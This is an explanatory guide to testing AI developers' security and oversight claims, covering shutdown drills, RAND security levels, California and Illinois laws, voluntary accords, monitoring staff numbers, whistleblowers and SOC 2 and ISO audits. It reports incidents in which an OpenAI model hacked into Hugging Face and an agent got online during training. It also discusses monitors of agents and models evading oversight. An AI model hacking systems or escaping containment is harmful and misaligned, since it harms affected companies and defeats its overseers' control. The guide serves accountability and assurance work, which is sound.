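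Stopping a run can take far longer than thirty-five seconds. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the training run in the September incident should have stopped automatically but didn't, so employees had to shut it down themselves, which they did roughly 150 minutes after the alarm. According to OpenAI, a job now stops automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This would remove the human delay, but it is a separate claim and needs its own test.

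The promise is only that the model's output stops within 35 seconds. A program the model has already started may keep running, and a message it has already sent may still take effect. A stricter promise would be that the job and every process it started stop within 35 seconds.

| Evidence | What it would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed drill | The time from the order to the last output, for the jobs tested | How other jobs behave, and whether anyone would give the order promptly in a real emergency |
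| Logs | How long past stops took, including those in real incidents | Whether any jobs or failed stops are missing, and whether the clocks were right |
| Configuration review | Whether a model needs Control Room's permission to run, and how long an old permission remains valid | Whether the system works under heavy load or when part of the network fails |

In a drill, the assessor should choose jobs from an inventory of machines, because Control Room's own list would omit any job that had never been connected to it. If 5% of jobs failed to stop in time, the chance that 60 randomly chosen jobs would all pass is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean drills are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Similar evidence for a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean drills, since 0.99^300 is about 4.9%. Few companies would let an outsider interrupt 300 real training jobs, so an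 assessor might have to use small test jobs for most of the drills, which would make them less realistic.

Random drills can easily miss rare and difficult cases, so the assessor should pick those deliberately. OpenAI has said it once set 10,000 agents to work together on a mathematical problem, and stopping that many is a harder test than stopping one chatbot. Another good test is to switch off Control Room and see whether the models stop. Read literally, the claim would be false if a single job took 40 seconds to stop. A less impressive but more believable claim would be that at least 99% of jobs stop within 35 seconds, and all within two minutes.

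OpenAI may eventually turn some of its own promises into checkable claims. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which set out an argument about risk and the evidence for it. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. Still, a written argument gives an assessor specific claims to challenge.

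### How much protection is enough?

A claim can be true and still describe weak security, so a buyer or regulator also needs a standard to judge it against. The most widely used standard for model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

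| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
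| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale makes the second step of the procedure much easier. "We protect our weights at SL3" specifies both an asset and an attacker, and readers can see that it doesn't cover attacks by a determined state. The claim is still hard to test directly. For SL5, a direct test would mean hiring 1,000 people for several years, which is impractical. RAND therefore lists protective measures for each level, which assessors can check. But the measures are only RAND's best judgement of what would stop each attacker, so a company could have all of them and still have its weights stolen.

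The sizes in the table date from 2024 and assume human attackers. In July 2026, an AI model broke into Hugging Face with no team of hackers directing it, so the number of people involved is becoming a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a developer at SL4 might still read its users' chats.

Some developers use RAND's scale in their own frameworks. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches RAND levels to dangerous abilities, for example SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a mass-casualty weapon and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. But Google presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions achieve much less if the others don't take them. Outsiders therefore can't prove the recommendations false by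 inspecting Google's servers, as they could with a claim about Google's own security.

xAI's Risk Management Framework from August 2025 went further in one respect. It stated that the company's security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. This is a claim about the present with a named attacker, though it came without the evidence that would let a reader judge it.

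Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why it matters which attackers a security claim covers. In May 2025, shortly before the company first applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a model, it revised the policy so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The standard kept its name, so a customer would have missed the change if they had written down only "meets ASL-3" and not the list of attackers.

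The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes something close to the second step. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. The code also lists objectives, such as keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights, restricting access to them and defending against insider threats. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

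The code therefore requires more than a general promise of good security, but it doesn't set a level on RAND's scale, and signatories can adopt different goals. Signing is optional, though it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, receives the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. A business customer can still ask a signatory for its Security Goal. Sharing a list of attackers reveals very little, so a company that refuses should explain why.

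### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Among other things, it has to describe:

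- the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders;
- how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its precautions against them;
- how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, some of which it must also report to the state.

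The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Developers must also publish a report for each new frontier model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part.

These frameworks are good places to look for promises because a company can face penalties for breaking its own framework or making false statements about following it. But the law requires companies to describe their security practices without setting a minimum for them, so a company could comply whether it meets SL2 or SL4. The list also leaves out the protection of users' data, which other laws cover.

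Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This helps investigators, who then know that a fuller version exists and roughly what it contains.

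A developer that writes its security framework in general terms has nothing to redact, so a heavily redacted framework may contain more real commitments than one with no redactions. A reader comparing two frameworks should count the statements specific enough to be false, including any that appear to have been redacted, and ignore how open each document looks.

### What happens when outsiders score the documents

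Researchers without access to a company can still compare what it promised with what it has published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to score 16 companies on their public documents. A company got a point for a question if its own material, up to the end of 2024, was enough to show that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

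The sixteen companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three questions, worth one point each, on cybersecurity for weights, a programme to detect insider threats and limiting access to the staff who need it. Together the companies earned about eight of the 48 possible points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and IBM, earned none.

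A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company neglected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons for silence. They also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect. Companies earned points based on their own documents, and nobody tested whether the controls worked.

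The commitments themselves were part of the problem. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. Read literally, it would never apply to a company whose new models were always slightly weaker than the leader's. By September the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been met, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months.

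Other indexes cover more topics but give less detail on security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models, from training data to usage policies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall doesn't necessarily mean individual companies became more secretive, because the 2025 edition added new questions and companies. AI21 Labs, for example, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

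Companies that write their own transparency reports and engage with the index's researchers score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into paperwork. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. The researchers say this is because these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on expert judgement. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The indicators fall into six areas, including risk assessment and governance, but none of these areas is devoted to security.

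All of these scores measure what companies say or publish. OpenAI led Wang and colleagues' ranking, and in July 2026 one of its models broke into another company's systems. The ranking did not cover containment, so anyone who had read 83% as a grade for security would have been badly misled. The scores are more useful for finding promises worth testing. If a supplier scored nothing for insider threats, a buyer can ask about them at the next meeting, and the answer may well be reassuring.

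### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

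The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*) and mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That last article quotes one academic who thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation and others who distrusted self-policing or found the language too vague. It also notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers, or had promised to.

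The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect by calling for someone outside the company to assess whether the controls work. It also says companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An incident could show that a company had broken this promise, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed. "Unintended" still needs a definition, since a company could say that it had intended a test but not its consequences.

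The promise of an external audit needs more rewriting before it can be checked. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess "robust internal controls", a phrase hardly more definite than "industry-standard security". Press accounts of the accord mention no deadline, no criteria for the audit and no duty to publish the result. A checkable version might read: "By 30 June 2027 an auditor with no other business with us will have tested how well we contain models in training and protect their weights, against criteria published in advance, and we will publish its conclusions and the number of problems still open." Everyone could see whether the company had met the deadline, even if only the auditor could see the evidence. The progress report that Wang and colleagues recommend, six months after signing, would be due at the end of March 2027.

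## Using staffing, spending and insider reports as evidence

Keeping any security promise takes people and money, and outsiders can often count both more easily than they can inspect a network. These counts rarely prove that a promise is true, but they can sometimes show that it's false, because some jobs take more hours than a small team has. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists controls on personnel and access to personnel among the building blocks for checking AI treaties between states. It also separates checks that need the other side's cooperation from checks that don't. A buyer can read job adverts and LinkedIn profiles without the developer's help, but needs the developer to provide a staff list or a shift rota.

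### Where the figures come from

| Figure | Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of security staff | Company statements, staff lists, LinkedIn | The company may count content moderators, IT support or building guards |
| Seniority | Staff profiles, organisation chart | A "head of security" may manage nobody |
| Who can halt a project | Written policy, records of past halts | The person may need the chief executive's consent in practice |
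| Turnover | Personnel records, public departures | The company may leave out people who moved to other teams |
| Vacancies | Job adverts | A company can abolish a post instead of filling it |
| Budget | Internal accounts | The company may include product features or computing costs |
| Reporting lines | Organisation chart, annual reports | A chart doesn't show who wins arguments |

The easiest way to inflate a security headcount is to relabel other staff as security. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees says that 400 of them, or 8%, work on security. If that count includes 150 content moderators, 80 IT help desk staff and 40 guards, only 130 people remain, or 2.6%. The guards do protect the weights from someone walking out with a hard drive, but a buyer concerned about network break-ins would overestimate the relevant team threefold. Asking for job titles, and for last year's figure under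 the same definition, would expose most of this relabelling.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said the company expected to need roughly 5–10% of employees doing "security and security-adjacent work" to meet its ASL-3 security standard. Read broadly, "security-adjacent" could include most of the engineers who run the company's servers.

Budgets have the same problem, and expressing them as a percentage of technology spending makes it worse. AI developers spend so much on chips that even a generous security budget is a small share of the total, so comparing their percentage with a bank's is misleading. The dollar amount and how it has changed over time are more useful.

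A single job vacancy can be informative. In July 2020 a teenager and his accomplices tricked their way into Twitter's internal tools and took over accounts including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. New York's Department of Financial Services found that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. At Equifax, the credit bureau that lost data on some 148 million people in 2017, the security chief reported to the head of the legal department, not the head of IT. A committee of the US House of Representatives later blamed the breach partly on unclear lines of authority. Both investigations began after a breach, so they don't show how many companies with similar gaps avoided one.

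To check whether anyone has the power to halt a project, a buyer should ask who can stop a training run outside working hours without permission, and when someone last did. If nobody ever has, the company may be unusually careful, or nobody may actually have that power.

### Two people on watch at all hours

Suppose a developer says that two people are monitoring its training runs at all times. A week has 168 hours, so this takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time staff at 40 hours each. Holidays, sickness and training leave most people with about 44 working weeks a year, which raises the number to 8.4 × 52/44, or about 10.

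If a company claims that two people are monitoring at all times, a team of four can't do it without help. Each of them would have to work 84 hours a week and never take a holiday. On normal hours, the four supply 160 hours a week before leave and about 135 after it, which is less than the 168 needed to keep one person on duty. The buyer should ask about contractors and other offices before accusing anyone, because many companies pay an outside firm to cover the nights. The four can also take turns being on call overnight, but then the company should claim only that someone will answer an alarm.

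A team of twelve supplies about 406 hours a week after leave, which is enough to keep the seats filled only if its members spend no more than about 17% of that time in meetings, writing software or doing other work. Even then, they might all work office hours. The rota shows only what the company planned, so an assessor can check what happened using login records and the times at which staff answered alarms on a Sunday night. Better still, the assessor could set off a harmless alarm without warning and time the response.

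Security staff can also fail to act on warnings. In 2013, thieves took 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target, even though a team in Bangalore was monitoring the company's computers around the clock. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, that team saw an alert about the intrusion and passed it to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it in time.

Automated monitoring changes how many staff a developer needs. Two people can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so developers use software, often another AI model, to flag suspicious behaviour. Suppose it examines a million agent sessions a day and flags one in 1,000. At five minutes each, those 1,000 alarms take 83 hours a day to review, which requires about 17 people, allowing for leave. If the software flags only one in 10,000, two people can handle the reviews, but having someone on duty at all hours to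 receive the alarms still takes five.

A developer can shrink its monitoring team by making its monitors more accurate, or by making them less sensitive, so that they miss more. Headcount alone doesn't show which it did, so an assessor would have to plant known bad behaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. If software stops dangerous jobs automatically, the developer may not need staff on duty overnight, but it shouldn't then advertise human monitoring.

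The size of OpenAI's monitoring team would have been a poor guide to how its monitoring failed in July and September 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, alleges that the company assured the public its experiments ran under constant oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, or more than seven eight-hour shifts, and by OpenAI's own account, it found out from Hugging Face. In the September incident, an alert went off, but the run continued for hours.

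### What companies publish about their teams

The best-known headcounts from AI developers are for safety research, not security. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in an interview with Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and that about 16 remained. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote the same month that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Growth rates are hard to interpret without the team's starting size, because a team of ten that grows by 39% gains only four people.

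Both figures are more than two years old, and readers can learn little from either about who protects weights or chats. Studying whether models deceive people is a different job from watching for stolen passwords. The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois don't require developers to publish headcounts or security budgets.

US listed companies must disclose somewhat more, because the SEC's 2023 rule on incidents also requires them to describe their cybersecurity governance every year. They must name the board committee that oversees the risk, say which managers are responsible and what expertise they have, and explain how those managers keep the board informed. They must also say whether they use outside assessors. The SEC had proposed making companies identify directors with cybersecurity expertise, but dropped this from the final rule.

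An investor can therefore learn that an experienced security chief briefs the audit committee four times a year, but not whether that person has ten staff or a thousand. The rule also covers only risks that matter to shareholders, and private developers don't have to file these reports. A business customer can still use the SEC's list as questions for a developer, and also ask for the missing numbers, such as the number of security staff.

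### Whether bigger teams have fewer breaches

In April 2014 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that by the end of the year the bank would be spending more than $250 million annually on cybersecurity, with about 1,000 people working on it. That summer hackers stole contact details for 76 million households from the bank. They reportedly got in through a server that staff had neglected to upgrade to two-factor authentication.

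One bank is weak evidence, but broader studies also give only modest support for judging security by headcounts and budgets. Corey Angst and colleagues (2017) found that having more security technology did not in itself reduce breaches at US hospitals. The results depended on whether a hospital had made the technology part of its daily work or had adopted it mainly for show. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014), who also studied healthcare, found that organisations that invested before a breach had fewer security failures than those that invested after one, but that the benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had forced the spending.

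Reported breaches are also an unreliable measure of security. Julia Higgs and colleagues (2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach, especially if the committee was new. Those companies may have set up committees because they already had security problems, or they may have become better at detecting breaches. A well-staffed AI developer may likewise look worse than a negligent one that fails to notice its breaches. A very small security team is still a reason for concern, but a large one gives buyers only limited reassurance.

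### The minimum in California's SB 27

Kwon and Johnson's result is a warning for anyone who wants to make safety spending compulsory, as a California bill would allow. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would let the governor's Office of Emergency Services require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, say in *Analyzing SB 27* that the power would begin in July 2027.

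The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes this as "minimums to spend on safety and security", but the minimums are measured in computing power, not dollars or staff. Much ordinary security work, such as reviewing access rights or screening new employees, uses almost no computing power. A developer could therefore meet a high minimum by running large tests of its models while leaving its chat database open to half the company.

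Relabelling would also be easy. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research and development and 5% for safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product, so the company could count that work under either heading. Moving 10 percentage points of it from research and development to safety would triple the safety share to 15% without changing the work being done.

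The California bill would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) mentions independent evaluators who would verify these reports. But Lifland and colleagues point out that verification would become compulsory only in October 2028, and that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. They also object that each developer could choose its own method of measuring computing power. The legislature has yet to consider the bill, so these provisions may change.

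An earlier case gives reason to doubt such figures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune, citing people familiar with the work of the team doing this research, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Without these sources, the public would have had only OpenAI's promise to go on.

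### What Peiter Zatko said about Twitter

After the 2020 hack, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a respected hacker known as Mudge, to run its security. It fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a long disclosure to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Washington Post and CNN published it in August.

Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees could reach its live systems and users' data, and that the company kept too few logs to know what they did there. He also alleged that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and that Twitter didn't reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, sometimes because it had lost track of it. Users couldn't have discovered any of this from the app. Independent assessors had been examining Twitter's security programme under a 2011 FTC order,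 but if they noticed these problems, the public didn't hear about it.

Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and weak leadership, and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. It said that engineers and product staff could enter the live systems only with a business reason, and that automatic checks kept out laptops with outdated software. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, added the allegations to his case. He bought the company that October, and no court ever tried the main claims.

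Some outside evidence fits Zatko's account. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee, who had looked up dissidents' details, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. The following January the Washington Post reported another former employee's complaint that engineers could still post from any user's account. Neither proves that half the staff had access. An auditor with the company's list of permissions could probably have checked that claim within days. An insider's report is therefore most useful when it specifies exactly which record an investigator should check.

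Insiders can be wrong. They may resent their employer, or know one department well and guess about the rest. It helps to ask what the person saw first-hand and whether documents from the time support the account, then check the allegation by the same procedure used for a company's promise.

### Who can speak, and to whom

Contracts have kept some AI employees quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect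 people who report lawbreaking, but much of what the group feared wasn't illegal.

California's SB 53 partly filled that gap. It protects employees who report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. But the act covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protections, so workers at the outside firm that covers a developer's night shift may have none under this act.

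Illinois adopted a similar definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and lets them use a state hotline. New York's general labour law is broader in one way, because it has protected former employees and independent contractors since 2022.

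These AI laws give little protection to someone who reports that "deleted" chats are still on a server, since a broken privacy promise is rarely a catastrophic risk. That person would usually have to rely on general whistleblower law and show that they reasonably believed the company was breaking some other rule.

Telling an independent safety group is riskier still. In the same week as the White House accord, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He said California protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the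 press.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about what happened. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Nolan cites a report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. An assessor might need such information, but it would also be useful to an attacker.

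Without seeing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge who is right. But other employees at the company may now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions, which would also make audit interviews less useful. A developer could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on which employees may speak freely and what they may show.

Anonymous channels are safer for employees but don't remove all the risk. The Illinois law requires large developers to run an internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and report quarterly to directors and officers, excluding anyone implicated. SB 53 has a similar requirement. In a team of four, however, the details of a complaint may identify its author. The developer also still decides what to investigate.

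A buyer can ask how many reports the channel receives. NAVEX, which runs such hotlines, found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2023, on every subject from harassment to fraud. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 a year. If it has received none, its staff may not know about the channel or may not trust it. The buyer should also ask how many reports concerned security, how many the company confirmed and how long it took to fix the problems.

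## Judging security certificates and technical proofs

When a business customer asks an AI developer how well it protects data, the developer is more likely to send certificates and auditors' reports than a staff list. These documents are usually better evidence than a headcount because an outsider has examined the company's controls. But the developer chooses which systems the outsider examines, and a buyer who reads only the front page may not learn which ones. A newer method, remote attestation, lets a user's phone check which software will handle a request before the phone sends any data.

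### What each document covers

The most common document is a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, introduced SOC reports in 2011, and only independent licensed accountants can issue them. The accountants examine the controls that protect customers' data and give an opinion on whether those controls are suitable and effective (*Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Journal of Accountancy). The result is strictly an opinion, not a certificate, as the AICPA's own podcast notes (*The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Journal of Accountancy), though many buyers treat it as a certificate.

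A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers how they worked over a period, usually six months or more according to TrustCloud, which sells compliance software. Suppose a developer's policy is to close a departing employee's account within 24 hours. For a Type I report, the accountants check that the company has a suitable procedure. For a Type II report, they also pick some people who left during the period and check when the company closed each account. A Type II report is therefore much better evidence that the company follows its own rules, though it isn't a stricter standard, because the list of controls can be the same in both.

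The developer chooses the accounting firm, the type of SOC 2 report and which of five subjects it covers: security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy (A-LIGN, *What's The Difference Between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?*). A buyer who cares how long the developer keeps chats should check that the report covers privacy or confidentiality, because a report on security alone may not test the developer's promises about retention.

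| Document | Who issues it | What they examine | Period | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | Design of controls | One date | Firm, systems, subjects, date |
| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | Design and operation of controls | Usually six months or more | Firm, systems, subjects, period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Certification body | How the company manages security risks | Three years, with yearly check-ups | Certification body, scope, which controls to apply |
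| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | How the company manages AI risks | Three years, with yearly check-ups | Certification body, scope, which controls to apply |
| Penetration-test summary | Security firm | Whether testers can break into the chosen systems | Days or weeks | Firm, targets, permitted methods, what customers see |

For ISO 27001, the certification body checks that the company has a working process for identifying security risks, choosing controls and correcting problems. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and the company must write a "Statement of Applicability" that explains which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The certificate may be a single page, so a buyer should ask for this statement too. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. Its requirements include assessing how the company's AI systems could affect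 people and assigning responsibility for those systems. A developer could hold this certificate and still have a model that escapes its sandbox, because the assessor examines how the company manages such risks but doesn't test the sandbox.

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022 (arc42, *SOC 2*). In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria, with guidance for auditors on prompt manipulation, tampering with training data, and monitoring of models. The new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them early (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Most buyers will therefore have to wait until 2028 for a Type II report that uses them. The AICPA is also revising the rules for how a company describes the system under examination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback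 on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It has also launched a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), but this certification is too new to have a track record.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

The best place to start reading a Type II report is the description of the system, because the accountants' opinion doesn't apply to anything outside it. Suppose the description covers only the developer's programming interface (API) and its enterprise chat service. The report would then cover a buyer's staff when they use the enterprise service at work, but not when they use free accounts at home.

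The buyer then lists what the description leaves out. Here that might be the consumer app, the training cluster, the tools researchers use and the cloud company that runs the servers. Accountants often "carve out" suppliers like the cloud company, which means they check how the developer supervises the supplier but don't test the supplier's own controls. The buyer would need a separate report for those. The report usually also lists things the customer must do, such as removing its own former employees from the service. If the customer doesn't do them, the developer's controls may not protect the customer's data.

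The next thing to check is the period the report covers. If this report runs from 1 January to 30 June 2026, it ends before the July attack on Hugging Face, and a similar failure at this developer in July would not appear in it. Developers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked that claim. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so quickly that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

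Exceptions are usually listed near the back of the report, in a long table of controls, tests and results. Suppose the accountants checked 25 of the 400 people who left during the period and found three whose accounts stayed open too long. That is 12%, which would mean 48 accounts if the sample was typical. The opinion at the front can still be favourable, because the accountants may decide that other controls made up for the failure. The buyer should ask how long the accounts stayed open, what they gave access to and whether anyone used them.

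A clean table doesn't rule out failures. If the company had mishandled 5% of departures, a random sample of 25 would include no mishandled cases about 28% of the time (0.95^25). The description of each test also matters, because "inspected the access log" is better evidence than "asked the manager". Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on the client's word.

Finally, the buyer should check the auditor. Accounting firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of the firm's work. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points readers to an AICPA database that shows each firm's status and the date of its latest review. The buyer should also compare the firm's size with its output. Ten accountants working 40 hours a week for 44 weeks work a total of 17,600 hours a year. If they sign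 1,000 reports that year, they have an average of less than 18 hours for each, including the writing.

Buyers can read other documents in the same order, though some leave out information. An ISO certificate gives its scope and dates but doesn't list the problems the assessor found, so the buyer has to ask for the assessor's report. A penetration-test summary should name the targets and the methods the testers were allowed to use. If they spent a week attacking only the public website, their failure to get in is little evidence that the training cluster is secure. The buyer should also ask how many serious flaws the testers found and whether they retested to confirm that the developer had fixed them.

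Ordinary users can't do any of these checks. SOC 2 reports go only to specified parties who know enough about the service to understand them. Some companies also publish a shorter SOC 3 report, but it leaves out the tests and their results.

### What the leading developers' certificates cover

By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advertised SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates. OpenAI listed its API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT among the products covered. Anthropic's certificates covered its commercial products, such as its API and the workplace version of Claude, and it announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Google's certificates, which also included ISO 42001, covered many cloud services, among them the one businesses use to access its Gemini models. xAI also said it had a SOC 2 Type II report.

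These are mainly certificates for products that businesses buy. The public lists don't show whether they cover the clusters where companies train unreleased models, so a buyer should assume they don't unless the scope names those clusters. The copy of a released model's weights on the servers that handle customer requests may well be in scope, while a copy on a research server may not be. OpenAI mentions its ISO 27001 certificate in its governance framework's chapter on protecting weights, which could give the impression that the certificate covers them, but only the certificate's scope can show whether it does.

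Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies an attacker, either. A developer that holds both could be at any level of RAND's scale.

### When the seal attracts the wrong companies

Some of the best evidence that certificates can mislead comes from websites. In the 2000s many sites displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular on the web. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from each site on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. (Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

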